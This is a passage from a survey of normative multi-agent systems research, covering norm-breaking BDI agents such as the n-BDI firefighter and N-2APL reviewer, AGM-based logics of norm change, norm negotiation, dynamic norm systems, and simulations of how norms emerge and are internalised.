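| The chance of saving a victim rises to 75 per cent | Obeys | Disobeys | Disobeys (−0.10) |
| The brigade dismisses anyone who disobeys | Obeys | Obeys if its job matters more than the victim | Obeys (0.67) |

The last n-BDI figure assumes that the firefighter's desire to avoid dismissal has degree 1. Only n-BDI responds to both the victim's chances and the sanction. The pressured firefighter ignores the fact that obeying may save its life. It might still leave the building to survive, but the norm would not influence that decision.

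This sensitivity makes an n-BDI agent harder for others to rely on. A colleague outside the building can predict what the BOID firefighter will do from its ranking and the size of the fire, but would also need to know where the victims are and how much the firefighter values its life to predict what the n-BDI firefighter will do. A brigade that adopted the norm so that everyone would leave together might prefer BOID agents.

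### Testing the firefighter

Criado and colleagues tested n-BDI in a simulated building, a square grid with sides of 3 to 10 cells and a door on one side. A fire starts in a random cell, and another breaks out at every step. The firefighter carries victims to the door one at a time and dies if the flames cut off its way out. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims.

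They compared five firefighters. One ignored the norm and never aborted a rescue. Another followed a fixed rule of leaving when more than 31 per cent of the cells around it were on fire. The other three used n-BDI and differed only in their desires. The empathetic firefighter valued its own life and the victims' lives at 1 each, the coward valued the victims' lives at 0.5, and the brave one valued its own life at 0.5. With the probabilities from the worked example, the coward's willingness to abort would be 0.23 and the brave firefighter's −0.03, so only the brave one would stay.

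| Firefighter | Victims saved (%) | Firefighter survives (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96 | 22.49 | 22.48 |
| Fixed rule | 80.95 | 79.16 | 63.14 |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83 | 76.80 | 66.76 |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22 | 79.80 | 66.17 |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87 | 36.46 | 36.41 |

Success is the product of the other two figures. The percentage of victims saved is relative to the average number saved by the firefighter who ignores the norm, which is why that firefighter scores almost 100 on this measure.

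The empathetic firefighter was 3.6 percentage points more successful than the one with the fixed rule, a relative improvement of just under 6 per cent. The coward survived about as often as the fixed-rule firefighter and saved more victims. Criado and colleagues concluded that flexible reasoning about norms helps agents adapt to changing surroundings. They thought the gain was small because only one firefighter attended each rescue, but they did not test a team.

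The comparison favours n-BDI in one respect. The fixed-rule firefighter considered only the flames around it, while the n-BDI firefighters also used their distance from the door and from any victims they could see. This extra information could account for some or all of the improvement, so a fixed rule that used the same distances would have been a fairer comparison. Criado and colleagues did choose the best threshold for each method beforehand, 0.31 for the fixed rule and 0.08 for n-BDI.

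The experiment also tested only part of the design, the decision of when to break a single norm that never changes. The norm's importance stayed at 0.64 throughout, no norm carried a sanction, and the firefighter never received a new norm or had to choose between two.

### A weaker meaning of "norm-autonomous"

Criado and colleagues call n-BDI agents norm-autonomous, meaning that norms represented explicitly in an agent's mind influence its behaviour. They credit this definition to Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's work on norm acceptance. Such an agent must acquire norms, decide whether to accept them, recognise when they apply and decide whether to comply. Unlike Verhagen's definition, theirs does not require the agent to be able to change its norms.

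The weaker meaning makes sense because Criado and colleagues contrast norm-autonomous agents with norm-programmed ones, whose designers build the norms into the code. An agent that can consider a norm and refuse to follow it has much more freedom than a norm-programmed one. Criado and colleagues do not cite Verhagen, so they may not have been narrowing his definition. As a result, the same name covers agents that can rewrite their norms and agents that can only disobey them. Under the weaker definition, BOID agents and those of López y López and colleagues count as norm-autonomous, and Criado and colleagues describe both this way.

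All three designs let an ordinary agent judge either its goals or its norms, but none lets it generate a norm. A BOID agent that puts obligations before desires comes closest to judging whether its goals are legitimate, because an obligation can stop a desire from becoming a goal. However, the agent cannot judge whether the obligation itself is good. The pressured agent and the n-BDI agent instead use their goals to judge whether a norm is worth obeying.

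An n-BDI agent's norms can change while it runs, but the experts make the changes, by announcing new norms and by rating the importance of abolished ones at 0. A rating of 0 does not always work. If the second expert in the example lowers its rating from 0.2 to 0, its rating moves further from the other two, so the firefighter trusts it less and the norm's importance rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.65. The firefighter drops the norm completely only when every expert agrees that it has been abolished.

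The n-BDI firefighter cannot add an exception to the norm, even if the norm works badly whenever a victim is within reach. It can only break the norm each time, so its colleagues see repeated violations and have no new norm to plan around.

### Breaking a norm and accepting the sanction

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, an extension of the programming language 2APL for building norm-aware agents. These agents consider their goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan, and may break a norm and accept the sanction if this serves their interests overall.

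Their example is an agent that has agreed to review papers for a conference. An organisation outside the agent sends it an obligation with a deadline and a sanction:

obligation(*reviewer*, *review returned*, *5 pm Friday*, *blacklisted*)

The agent adopts the goal of returning the review. The priority of this goal depends entirely on how much the agent wants to avoid the blacklist. If a family emergency then takes up the rest of Friday and matters more, the agent attends to the emergency and accepts being blacklisted.

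Deadlines make this decision partly a scheduling problem. The agent takes its possible plans in order of priority and adds each one to its timetable if everything already there can still finish on time. It leaves out any plan that would break a prohibition at least as important as the plan's goal. Tasks that need its full attention, such as reviewing, must be done one at a time, but others, such as eating a sandwich and riding a train, can overlap.

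Alechina and colleagues also assume that no number of less important goals can outweigh a more important one. For example, an agent that ranks a major conference above workshops would miss the deadlines for ten workshop reviews to finish one conference review. They make this assumption to keep the problem manageable. Finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, but their method takes time that grows only with the square of the number of plans.

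The drawback is that the agent may break more norms than necessary. Suppose three reviews are equally important, and there is time either for the first alone or for the second and third together. The best choice is to do the second and third. By Alechina and colleagues' standard, an agent that does only the first is still rational, because it could not add either of the others without dropping the first, which is equally important.

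The agent also fulfils an obligation only to avoid the sanction. Once the deadline for a review has passed, it drops the task because it can no longer avoid the blacklist. The organisers might still have wanted the review an hour late, but the agent's reasoning doesn't represent what the review is for. The pressured agent has the same limitation, because it too obeys only when there is a threat.

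Alechina and colleagues took the idea of social and selfish agents from BOID. A social agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals and meets every obligation for which it has a workable plan. At worst, a selfish agent incurs every sanction in the system. The ranking is fixed while the agent runs, and the organisation writes the norms. A reviewer agent that thinks a deadline is unreasonable can therefore miss it but cannot ask for a later one.

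### Rules that people can override in advance

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) study conflicts in which neither side is simply the agent's own goal. Their example is a care robot deciding whether to give a patient medicine. Respect for the patient's autonomy can conflict with preventing harm, and the right choice also depends on how urgently the patient needs the medicine.

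They map the decision on a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing a situation to acting on it, and use input from stakeholders to work out what should happen. They then turn the choice into defeasible rules, which apply unless a further condition, called a defeater, overrides them. A designer might write, for example:

- When a dose is due, give it to the patient.
- Unless the patient refuses, in which case do not give it.
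- Unless the medicine is critical, in which case call a nurse.

The defeaters in these rules let the priority between respecting autonomy and preventing harm depend on what is at stake. A patient can refuse a vitamin tablet without further discussion, but if the patient refuses heart medicine, a nurse is called. A BOID agent that ranked every obligation to respect autonomy above every obligation to prevent harm would treat both refusals alike unless its designer wrote similar conditions into its rules.

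Involving stakeholders also helps settle value judgments that the firefighter designs leave to the programmer. In their experiment, Criado and colleagues chose the numbers that set how much the firefighter values its own life against the victims' lives. Patients and nurses are better placed than a programmer to say when a robot should accept a refusal, but stakeholders may disagree. A patient might want every refusal respected, while a relative might want the robot to call for help each time, and someone then has to decide whose view goes into the rules.

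Townsend and colleagues note that normative principles may change which courses of action are open to the robot. This does not change the principles or the rules themselves. If a patient accepts a critical medicine but asks to take it an hour later, the robot has no good response under the three rules above. A person would have to write another exception and check that it did not let the patient postpone the medicine indefinitely.

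## The logic of norm change, 2005–2016

The care robot could write the missing exception itself if its rules gave it that power. Boella and colleagues included such powers in their 2006 definition of a normative multi-agent system, in which the norm system specifies how agents may modify the norms. They found an earlier definition by Jones and Carmo unsatisfactory because it described agents that could violate their norms but left out the agents' control over those norms.

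In Verhagen's thesis, a norm-autonomous agent changes norms in its own mind. Under the 2006 definition, which he helped write, a robot changes a depot's norm by acting in a role, such as legislator, that the norm system creates. The system keeps order and adapts to new circumstances through the agents in these roles.

A shared procedure lets everyone find out which norms are in force. But the procedure is itself a norm, so asking who may change it leads back to the regress of norms that judge norms. The definition also does not specify how agents work internally, so a robot that voted on norms at random would still be modifying them in the required way.

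### From repealed laws to revised beliefs

A procedure for changing norms needs a clear account of what the norm system contains after the change. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied this problem in legal codes. Deleting a norm from a code may not be enough to repeal it, because it may still follow from other norms that remain in force. Peter Gärdenfors joined them, and the three developed a general theory of how to change a set of sentences, called AGM after their initials. Researchers have since used it mostly to model changes in belief.

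The theory describes three operations on a set of sentences *K*:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows, even if the result contains a contradiction. In law, this corresponds to issuing a new norm.
- Contraction, *K* − *p*, removes enough for *p* no longer to follow. This corresponds to repeal.
- Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* but keeps the result consistent. This corresponds to amendment.

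Revision combines the other two operations, in a formula known as the Levi identity:

*K* \* *p* = (*K* − not-*p*) + *p*

Suppose someone believes that all European swans are white and that Sweden is in Europe. They trap a Swedish swan and see that it is black. To revise their beliefs, they first give up enough of them that "this swan is not black" no longer follows. They might weaken "all European swans are white" to "all European swans are white or black". Then they add the belief that this swan is black.

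They could equally have given up the belief that Sweden is in Europe. AGM does not choose between these options, but it requires people to give up as little as possible. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 2016), first published in 1985, made this precise with partial meet contraction. To remove *p*, one finds all the largest parts of *K* from which *p* does not follow, selects one or more of them, and keeps what the selected parts have in common. The contractions built this way are exactly those that satisfy AGM's six basic postulates.

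### Norms as pairs

In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016) applied the theory to norms again, using a framework they first proposed in 2009. They replaced AGM's sentences with pairs (*a*, *x*), each meaning that if *a* is the case, *x* is obligatory.

To work out what follows from a set of pairs, they used input/output logic, which Makinson and Leendert van der Torre had developed. The input is the facts of a situation, and the output is what is obligatory in it. The logic keeps the two separate, so the fact that there is a spill in the corridor does not make the spill obligatory.

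The simplest version, simple-minded output, applies every norm whose condition follows from the facts and collects the resulting obligations with their logical consequences. Basic output adds reasoning by cases. Suppose one norm requires a depot's robots to keep their lights on by day and another requires the same by night. A robot in a windowless store does not know whether it is day or night. It must keep its lights on under basic output, because it would have to in either case. It has no such obligation under simple-minded output, because neither condition follows from what it knows. Reusable output adds chaining, which lets one norm's obligation satisfy the condition of another.

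AGM's basic postulates for contraction then become requirements on removing a norm:

| Postulate | Requirement for removing (*a*, *x*) |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result includes every norm that follows from it |
| Inclusion | The result includes no norm that did not follow before |
| Vacuity | If (*a*, *x*) did not follow before, nothing changes |
| Success | (*a*, *x*) no longer follows, unless it follows from no norms at all |
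| Recovery | Adding (*a*, *x*) back restores everything lost |
| Extensionality | Removing an equivalent norm gives the same result |

AGM has two further postulates about conjunctions, but they do not apply here because the framework does not define the conjunction of two norms. Boella and colleagues showed that the remaining six are consistent with one another in some input/output logics but not others. The recovery postulate can hold for basic output but not for simple-minded output.

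The example of the robots' lights shows why. Suppose the depot starts with a single norm that robots must always keep their lights on, and the manager removes the consequence that they must do so by day. The depot has to drop the general norm, because it implies that consequence, but it can keep the part about the night. The manager then adds the norm about the day again. Under basic output, the day and night norms together imply the general one, so the depot has recovered everything. Under simple-minded output, the two norms remain separate, and the robot in the windowless store has lost an obligation.

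The failure of recovery matters less than it may seem. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) explains that many researchers reject recovery even for beliefs, and that the Levi identity produces well-behaved revisions without it.

A deeper difficulty is that AGM treats two sets of sentences as the same if they have the same consequences, whereas the wording of a rule book affects how it changes. Suppose a depot requires heavy loads to take the lift and defines a load as heavy if it weighs over 20 kilograms. A second depot has the same rules and also an explicit norm that loads over 20 kilograms must take the lift. The extra norm makes no difference until both depots raise the definition of "heavy" to 30 kilograms. A 25-kilogram load may then use the stairs in the first depot but must still take the lift in the second. Maranhão and colleagues make the same point with a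 criminal code in which the age of legal competence changes.

Logicians can avoid this difficulty by working with a base, which is the list of norms that somebody issued, without their consequences. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre found that results about belief bases generally carry over to norm bases, while results about full AGM theories carry over much less well. This is fairly encouraging for modelling rule books, because legislators edit the base.

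### An unwanted consequence

Let *a* stand for "there is a spill in the corridor", *b* for "the corridor is closed" and *c* for "deliveries stop". A depot has two norms:

- (*a*, *b*): if there is a spill, the corridor must be closed.
- (*b*, *c*): if the corridor is closed, deliveries must stop.

Under reusable output, a further norm follows in two steps. If deliveries must stop whenever the corridor is closed, they must also stop when it is closed and there is a spill. This norm is written (*a* and *b*, *c*). Combining it with (*a*, *b*) gives (*a*, *c*), so deliveries must stop if there is a spill.

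The manager notices that a few drops of oil are enough to stop deliveries, and decides to repeal (*a*, *c*). She cannot delete it from the rule book, because nobody wrote it there. If she keeps both original norms, the same two steps produce it again, so she has to remove or reword at least one of them.

The logician Sven Ove Hansson gave a general method for such cases. One finds every smallest group of norms that jointly implies the unwanted consequence, and removes at least one norm from each group. Here the only such group contains both norms. The method permits the manager to remove either of them, or both:

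| Change | When there is a spill | When painters close the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove (*a*, *b*) | Nobody has to close the corridor | Deliveries must stop |
| Remove (*b*, *c*) | The corridor must close, but deliveries may go on | Deliveries may go on |
| Remove both | Nobody has to close the corridor | Deliveries may go on |
| Narrow (*b*, *c*) to (*b* and not *a*, *c*) | The corridor must close, but deliveries may go on | Deliveries must stop |

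The last row uses refinement, an operation that Juliano Maranhão introduced for adding exceptions to norms. Refinement removes the consequence the manager dislikes and keeps the rest. It also provides a way to amend a norm, which the theory of norm acceptance and the n-BDI firefighter both lacked. The narrower norm already followed from the old one, so nobody has to invent it.

Other logicians would leave (*b*, *c*) in the rule book and change when it applies. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo add a defeater, here a rule that (*b*, *c*) does not apply to spills. Their model also records time, so it can distinguish cancelling a norm's past effects from ending only its future ones. This distinction would matter if the depot had already sanctioned a robot for delivering during a spill. Another approach keeps two conflicting norms and changes which one takes priority. Alchourrón criticised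 logics of this general kind because they hide the fact that somebody has revised a premise. Maranhão and colleagues, however, think AGM is better suited to modelling which norms belong to a system, and the defeater approach to modelling which norms have effects.

The problem also depends on the choice of logic. Under simple-minded output, (*a*, *c*) never follows, so the manager has nothing to repeal. Reusable output chains norms, treating an obligation as though somebody had already met it. If there is a spill and nobody closes the corridor, reusable output still requires deliveries to stop, even though robots are still using the corridor.

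### Choosing which norm goes

Lawyers' principles for ranking norms sometimes help with the choice. If a fire inspector issued (*a*, *b*) and the manager issued (*b*, *c*), the inspector's higher authority is a reason to keep (*a*, *b*). If the manager issued both, authority gives no reason to prefer either one. The principles that favour later or more specific norms do not obviously apply either, because they are meant for norms that conflict, and these two are compatible.

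Maranhão and colleagues show the same gap in an invented example about Brazil. One rule makes Brasília the capital, and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A new rule then puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. Because the new rule is later, it overrides the consequence that the administration must be in Brasília, but it does not determine which of the old rules to drop. The legislator could let the administration leave the capital, although other laws may assign the capital a budget for government offices. The legislator could instead remove Brasília's status as capital, but that would not make Rio the capital and might leave the country without one.

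The principles can also contradict each other. Suppose an old rule lets electricity companies use the edges of roads for their lines, and a new one lets private companies that run roads use the edges commercially. If a road company demands a fee, it can cite the later rule, while the electricity company can reply that the older rule is more specific. The road company can also claim that its rule is the more specific one, since it covers only privately run roads.

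Sometimes a contradiction between norms can be removed by changing either an obligation or how the norms classify something. Maranhão and colleagues compare court decisions about whether police with a search order may read the messages on a phone. A search order covers property, but police need a separate order to intercept communications, and stored messages resemble both property and communications. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice at first treated them as communication and later as stored data. Germany's Constitutional Court also declined to treat stored data as communication. In a similar case, *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court instead made an exception to the power to search. All these solutions remove the contradiction, so the judges needed other grounds for choosing, such as how much they valued privacy and how each change would affect other laws that use the same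 concepts.

### The social delegation cycle

A court or a manager can make such choices alone, but a group of agents may have to agree on them. In *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) reported a shift, identified at a 2007 workshop, from a legal view of these systems to an interactionist one, which puts more weight on how norms emerge from interactions between agents.

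Boella and van der Torre (2006) had already proposed a model of this kind in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*. They saw drawbacks in the alternatives to negotiation. A designer cannot easily write norms in advance for a system that new agents may join. An agent that legislates alone is vulnerable to attack or fraud. Spontaneous conventions develop slowly and are hard to change. Negotiation avoids these problems but needs a fair and efficient procedure.

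In the social delegation cycle model, agents start with desires and negotiate a goal for the group. A negotiator may propose only goals that merge the agents' desires acceptably. For example, a merger of two agents' desires must not give one agent's desires full preference over the other's.

The agents then negotiate a norm to achieve the goal. A proposal lists what each agent must do, together with sanctions the agents want to avoid or rewards they want. It must be possible for everyone to meet the new obligations and all existing ones, and doing so must achieve the group's goal.

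Finally, each agent accepts the norm if the norm fulfils a desire that would otherwise go unfulfilled, and if every other agent would do best to comply as long as the rest comply. An agent doesn't check whether it would comply itself, but all the others check this, so if they all accept the norm, each has a reason to comply when the rest do.

Boella and van der Torre illustrate the negotiation with three agents and five tasks. The agents have agreed on the goal of getting all five done, though each would rather not do any work itself.

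| Agent | Tasks it can do | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

Agent 1 makes the first proposal. Agent 2 accepts it, but agent 3 rejects it. Agent 2 then offers to take on task 3 as well, and the others accept. In another version, agent 3 makes the second proposal and keeps only task 5 for itself, leaving agent 2 with three tasks. That proposal fails, and agent 1 breaks off the negotiation. To foresee such an outcome, an agent has to reason backwards from the possible endings. This reasoning requires a limit on the length of the negotiation and is much harder if the agents do not know each other's desires.

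Sanctions matter most in larger groups, where a task may need most, but not all, of the agents who can do it. An agent could then stay idle and still enjoy the result. The others would foresee this and refuse the norm, unless a sanction made idleness the worse choice. By contrast, a norm to drive on the right needs no sanction, because nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right.

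The cycle comes closer to norm autonomy than the firefighter designs did, since ordinary agents generate a norm and then judge it. However, they judge it by their desires, and no step in the cycle checks whether those desires are legitimate. Agents that all wanted to keep a rival out of the depot could therefore negotiate a stable norm for doing so. Each negotiator can reject a proposal, but the model also allows representatives to negotiate, and the rival might not have one.

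The formal model also cannot remove norms, only add them. A norm that has outlived its purpose stays in force and can block a better one if agents could not obey both. AGM contraction could identify which sets of norms would make room for the new one, and the agents could then negotiate over these sets. Boella and van der Torre present the cycle as a framework in which others can design actual procedures. They leave out permissions and constitutive norms, so their agents could not negotiate an exception for ambulances or a new definition of "heavy".

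### Norms that change with circumstances

AGM and the delegation cycle treat each change as a separate event. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, instead built changes into the norm system from the start. In earlier systems of the kind they studied, an action forbidden in one situation was forbidden whenever that situation recurred. They pointed out that a society may have different norms in peace and in war, and a computer system may need different norms under different levels of cyber-attack.

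A dynamic norm system has its own state, separate from the state of the world. It consists of a set of norm states, a starting norm state, a function that determines which actions are forbidden in each combination of world state and norm state, and a function that updates the norm state as the world changes.

For example, suppose a producer makes one item at a time and two consumers keep asking for it. A static norm that forbids serving either consumer starves that consumer. If no norm restricts the producer, it may keep serving the same consumer forever. A dynamic system can have two norm states, "first consumer's turn" and "second consumer's turn", and switch between them after each item. Both consumers then get what they need, even though the producer faces the same situation every time.

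Huang and colleagues studied how hard norm synthesis is. The task is to decide, given a description of the agents and an objective, such as that every request eventually succeeds, whether any norm system would guarantee the objective if all the agents complied. This problem is NP-complete for static systems and EXPTIME-complete for dynamic ones, which means that for dynamic systems any method needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the description in the worst case. Huang and colleagues still found the result encouraging because it limits how many norm states a designer has to consider.

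They also studied norm recognition, in which a newcomer knows a list of possible norm systems and must find out which one is in force. It sees only part of what happens and cannot observe the norms directly. Checking whether the newcomer will succeed whatever it does takes polynomial time, so it remains practical as systems grow. Checking whether it has at least one way to succeed is PSPACE-complete. This takes a moderate amount of memory, but no known method is fast in every case.

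Suppose the newcomer joins a crowd of consumers who all want the same item, and the producer serves them either in a fixed rotation or from a queue. If everyone asks again as soon as they are served, both systems produce the same order, and the newcomer cannot tell them apart however long it watches. It can tell them apart if it can cancel a request and ask again, because it would go to the back of a queue but keep its place in a rotation. Huang and colleagues also show that the designer can make the system easier to recognise. If the rotation skips every other consumer, the newcomer will identify the system no matter what the newcomer does.

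The agents in this model have very little norm autonomy. They cannot break a norm, because the norms are hard constraints, although Huang and colleagues suggest that a later version could attach penalties to forbidden actions instead. They also cannot change a norm, because the update function fixes every change in advance, much as Briggs and Cook fixed the sets of laws their robots could fall back on. A consumer with an urgent need might see that strict turns work badly, but it can only wait for its turn. For the same reasons, the model does not meet the 2006 definition of a normative multi-agent system.

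### Reasons for a change

Maranhão and colleagues list several reasons why a judge may reconstruct a norm. The law may leave a gap, its words may be ambiguous or vague, two norms may contradict each other, or applying a norm as written may defeat its purpose. Logic can be used to detect a contradiction and work out what would remove it. Recognising the other problems requires knowing what the words mean, which cases arise and what the norm is for.

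The manager's reason for repealing (*a*, *c*) was of this last kind. Her norms were consistent, so a robot that checked them for contradictions would have found nothing to fix. She objected because halting every delivery over a few drops of oil did more harm than good. AGM applies only after she has reached that judgement, since the norm to remove is one of its inputs.

Some later models also represent the purposes of the norms. One uses values to guide how far an interpreter should broaden or narrow a legal definition. In another, Maranhão writes values as rules that the interpreter can revise along with the norms. A robot with such a model could connect the norm about spills with the value of preventing falls, and prefer the change that protects people while disrupting deliveries the least. Somebody would still have to supply its first values. The robot would also have to notice that the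 norm was failing, for example from records of how often deliveries had stopped when nobody was at risk. Later researchers took up this kind of revision from data.

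## How norms arise and are internalised, 2001–2015

Managers knowingly change norms when they repeal a rule, and so do robots when they negotiate one. But nobody proposed or voted on the morning shift's norm that the robot with the heaviest load takes the lift first. The robots may have adjusted to one another until they all behaved alike, or they may have come to see the behaviour as something others demanded of them and passed the demand on. Researchers have simulated both processes but disagree about whether the first produces a norm.

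### A park without a law

In *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008) simulated a park with no law against littering. Half of the 100 agents litter at the start. At each step, two agents meet at random and each sees how the other behaves. An agent gains 0.5 points by littering and loses 0.5 by keeping the park clean, and every agent loses 0.01 points each time anyone litters. Some of the agents that keep the park clean punish the litterers they meet, and lose points themselves by doing so. A litterer stops littering after up to nine punishments, depending on how stubborn it is. All agents start with 100 points, and any agent that falls below 50 switches to the opposite behaviour.

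| Agents that punish | Cost of punishing | How the park ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | Everyone litters |
| 25% | 0.01 | Nobody litters |
| 50% | 0.01 | Nobody litters |
| 25% | 0.1 | Nobody litters |
| 25% | 0.5 | Differs from run to run |
| 25% | 1 or 10 | Everyone litters |

When only 10 per cent of the agents punished littering, the park became cleaner at first, but then the punishers ran short of points and began to litter themselves. This did not happen when a newspaper reported high levels of litter. Agents that had kept the park clean without punishing anyone could then start punishing too, and it was enough for 10 per cent of the agents to be committed punishers, even when punishing took 0.1 points from the punisher. The results fit the political scientist Robert Axelrod's claim that social norms work best against small offences that can be punished at little loss to the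 punisher.

Savarimuthu and colleagues wanted to study norms that disadvantage the individual but benefit society, and their payoffs do not quite fit that description. An agent gains 1 point by littering, while the 100 agents together lose 1 point, so the society's total is the same whether the park is clean or littered.

They also count a norm as established once all 100 agents behave alike. By this measure, the park where everyone litters has a littering norm, although nobody there demands that anyone litter. Similarly, the robots on a shift might all recharge at noon because their batteries run low then. This is a regularity, a pattern in what agents do, and a robot that recharged at two o'clock would violate no norm. The pattern would become a norm only if the robots believed they ought to recharge at noon.

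The punishers in the park believe from the start that nobody should litter. The simulation shows how they can impose this demand without a legislator, but it does not explain where the demand came from or how a litterer could come to share it instead of giving in.

### Watching, judging and pressing

Conte and Dignum (2001), in *From Social Monitoring to Normative Influence*, argued that imitation alone cannot explain how norms spread. People know that drivers should fasten their seat belts even where many drivers don't. Someone who learned norms only by copying the majority would sometimes learn the opposite of the norm. People can also distinguish a demand based on a norm from ordinary pressure, even though giving in to either may win approval.

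In their account, an agent first monitors others to learn how to behave. A robot that has just joined the depot can watch who enters the lift first and learn the local norms without revealing that it is new. It can also learn what happens to violators without being punished itself.

Once the robot has recognised a norm, it can judge the others by it. Conte and Dignum call this norm-based control. If too few of the others comply, the robot may then influence them by pressing them to obey. An agent that does this is more or less issuing norms itself, so a norm can spread through a society without an official announcing it.

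The agent need not be subject to the norm it defends. Pedestrians, for example, complain about bad drivers even though they may drive just as badly themselves. But Conte and Dignum limit who is entitled to judge. An atheist is not entitled to check whether a Catholic goes to church, but can object if the Catholic violates a norm of religious tolerance in the society they share.

Judging others can also lead an agent to reject the norm. A robot that sees everyone ignoring the rule about the loading bay might press them to obey it, or might conclude that the rule isn't worth keeping. The second response would be a step towards norm autonomy, because the robot would drop a norm after examining how it works in practice. Conte and Dignum raised the question of when control leads to influence, but their paper is conceptual and contains no simulation. They left the formation of norms to later work,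 though they suggested that agents might turn an average behaviour into a separate idea of what one ought to do.

### From a remark to a norm

The European research project EMIL (Emergence in the Loop) built an agent that could take this step. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte and Andrighetto (2010) argue that norms emerge in a society because, and to the extent that, they "immerge" in the minds of its members. The project's agent architecture, EMIL-A, developed from a norm-recognition module that Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues (2007) described in *On the Immergence of Norms*.

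Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) explain the architecture in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*. The agent receives everything it sees or hears as a four-part record of who acted or spoke, the action concerned, the type of input, and who observed it. The input may be a behaviour, a statement of fact, a request, a statement of what one must, may or must not do, or a judgement that something is right or wrong.

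Suppose a new robot hears "You must let the heaviest load go first." Because the message expresses an obligation, the robot stores it as a candidate normative belief. It would also store a judgement such as "It is rude to push ahead", but not a request such as "Could you let me go first?" The robot then pays attention to anything that confirms the candidate, including requests, statements and what other robots do at the lift.

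If the share of robots that comply passes a threshold, the robot forms the belief that the norm exists. It stores the belief on its normative board, a long-term memory that ranks norms by salience, meaning how prominent and active each norm seems in the group. If no confirmation comes within a fixed time, it forgets the candidate. With an invented threshold of 60 per cent, a new robot would respond as follows:

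| What the new robot hears | What it sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You must let the heaviest load go first" | Eight robots in ten do so | It recognises a norm |
| "You must let the heaviest load go first" | Three robots in ten do so | It does not recognise a norm |
| Nothing | All ten robots recharge at noon | It does not recognise a norm |

Before the robot acts on the new belief, it must form a normative goal and then decide whether to pursue it, as in the earlier theory of norm acceptance. If a more important goal conflicts with the normative goal, the robot sets the normative goal aside until circumstances change.

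EMIL-A separates norms from regularities: however often robots recharge at noon, this does not become a norm unless somebody says or implies that they ought to do it. But EMIL-A handles Conte and Dignum's seat-belt example badly. In a country where only a third of drivers wore seat belts, an agent with a threshold of 60 per cent would not recognise the norm, however often it heard about it. A lower threshold would help, but the agent would also mistake some eccentric demands for norms.

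### Recognisers and imitators

Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte compared agents that recognise norms with agents that cannot. The agents move around a grid and paint the cells they stand on red, black or grey. The simpler agents have two goals, to imitate their neighbours and to interfere as little as possible with the colours already there. They calculate interference from the cells they can see:

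- Painting red: 2 × black cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- Painting black: 2 × red cells + 0.75 × grey cells
- Painting grey: 0.75 × (red cells + black cells)

An agent that sees four red cells, three black and one grey would get an interference score of 6.75 for red, 8.75 for black and 5.25 for grey, so grey interferes least. But if it sees eight red cells, red scores 0 and grey scores 6. Once a colour is dominant, imitation and the wish to avoid interference both favour keeping it, even if grey would have been the better choice when the colours were mixed.

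The recognisers have the same goals, plus the goal of using the colour their most salient norm prescribes. They can also send messages such as "You must use grey." This version of the program includes only the recognition module, so the agents do not decide whether to accept a norm they have recognised.

The researchers varied the proportion of recognisers and ran each condition 30 times. Without recognisers, the world always ended in a single colour, which could be any of the three. The number of runs that ended with two colours rose linearly with the proportion of recognisers. Grey was always one of the two, and the share of grey cells also grew.

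Cecconi and colleagues concluded that imitation is enough where any solution will do, such as which side has priority on the road, but not where some solutions are better for society than others. Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. The messages could prescribe any colour, and the paper does not explain why grey gained. A recogniser considers only which norm is most salient, not whether a colour is good for the society. Cecconi and colleagues also acknowledge that any reason to prefer grey has to come from outside the model.

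The result about variety is easier to accept, because a recogniser has a reason to keep using a colour that neighbouring cells do not favour. Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, report a related effect from simulations in which a sudden barrier stops agents from moving between social settings. Agents that could recognise norms then formed new ones without intending to, whichever action was most common.

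### When an agent stops calculating

An EMIL-A agent that recognises a norm usually obeys it to avoid punishment. In *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (2010), Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte added a module that lets the agent internalise the norm, and called the result EMIL-I-A. Verhagen had measured internalisation by how closely an agent's own evaluations came to match the group's. In EMIL-I-A, internalisation changes the agent's reason for complying, so that its compliance no longer depends on reward or punishment.

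They illustrate the change with a driver at a red light. At first the driver weighs the time saved by driving on against the risk of a fine, and decides to stop. After reaching the same decision at many red lights, the driver stops without weighing anything.

Repetition alone is not enough, because the norm must also be highly salient. In an early version of EMIL-A, salience could only rise, so some norms came to interfere too much with the agents' decisions. In EMIL-I-A it can also fall, and each agent keeps its own estimate, based on these cues:

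| What the agent does or notices | Weight |
|---|---|
| It obeys the norm | +0.99 |
| It violates the norm | −0.99 |
| A neighbour obeys | +0.33 |
| A neighbour violates the norm and goes unpunished | −0.66 |
| Someone imposes a penalty without explaining it | +0.33 |
| Someone imposes a penalty and says which norm it is for | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

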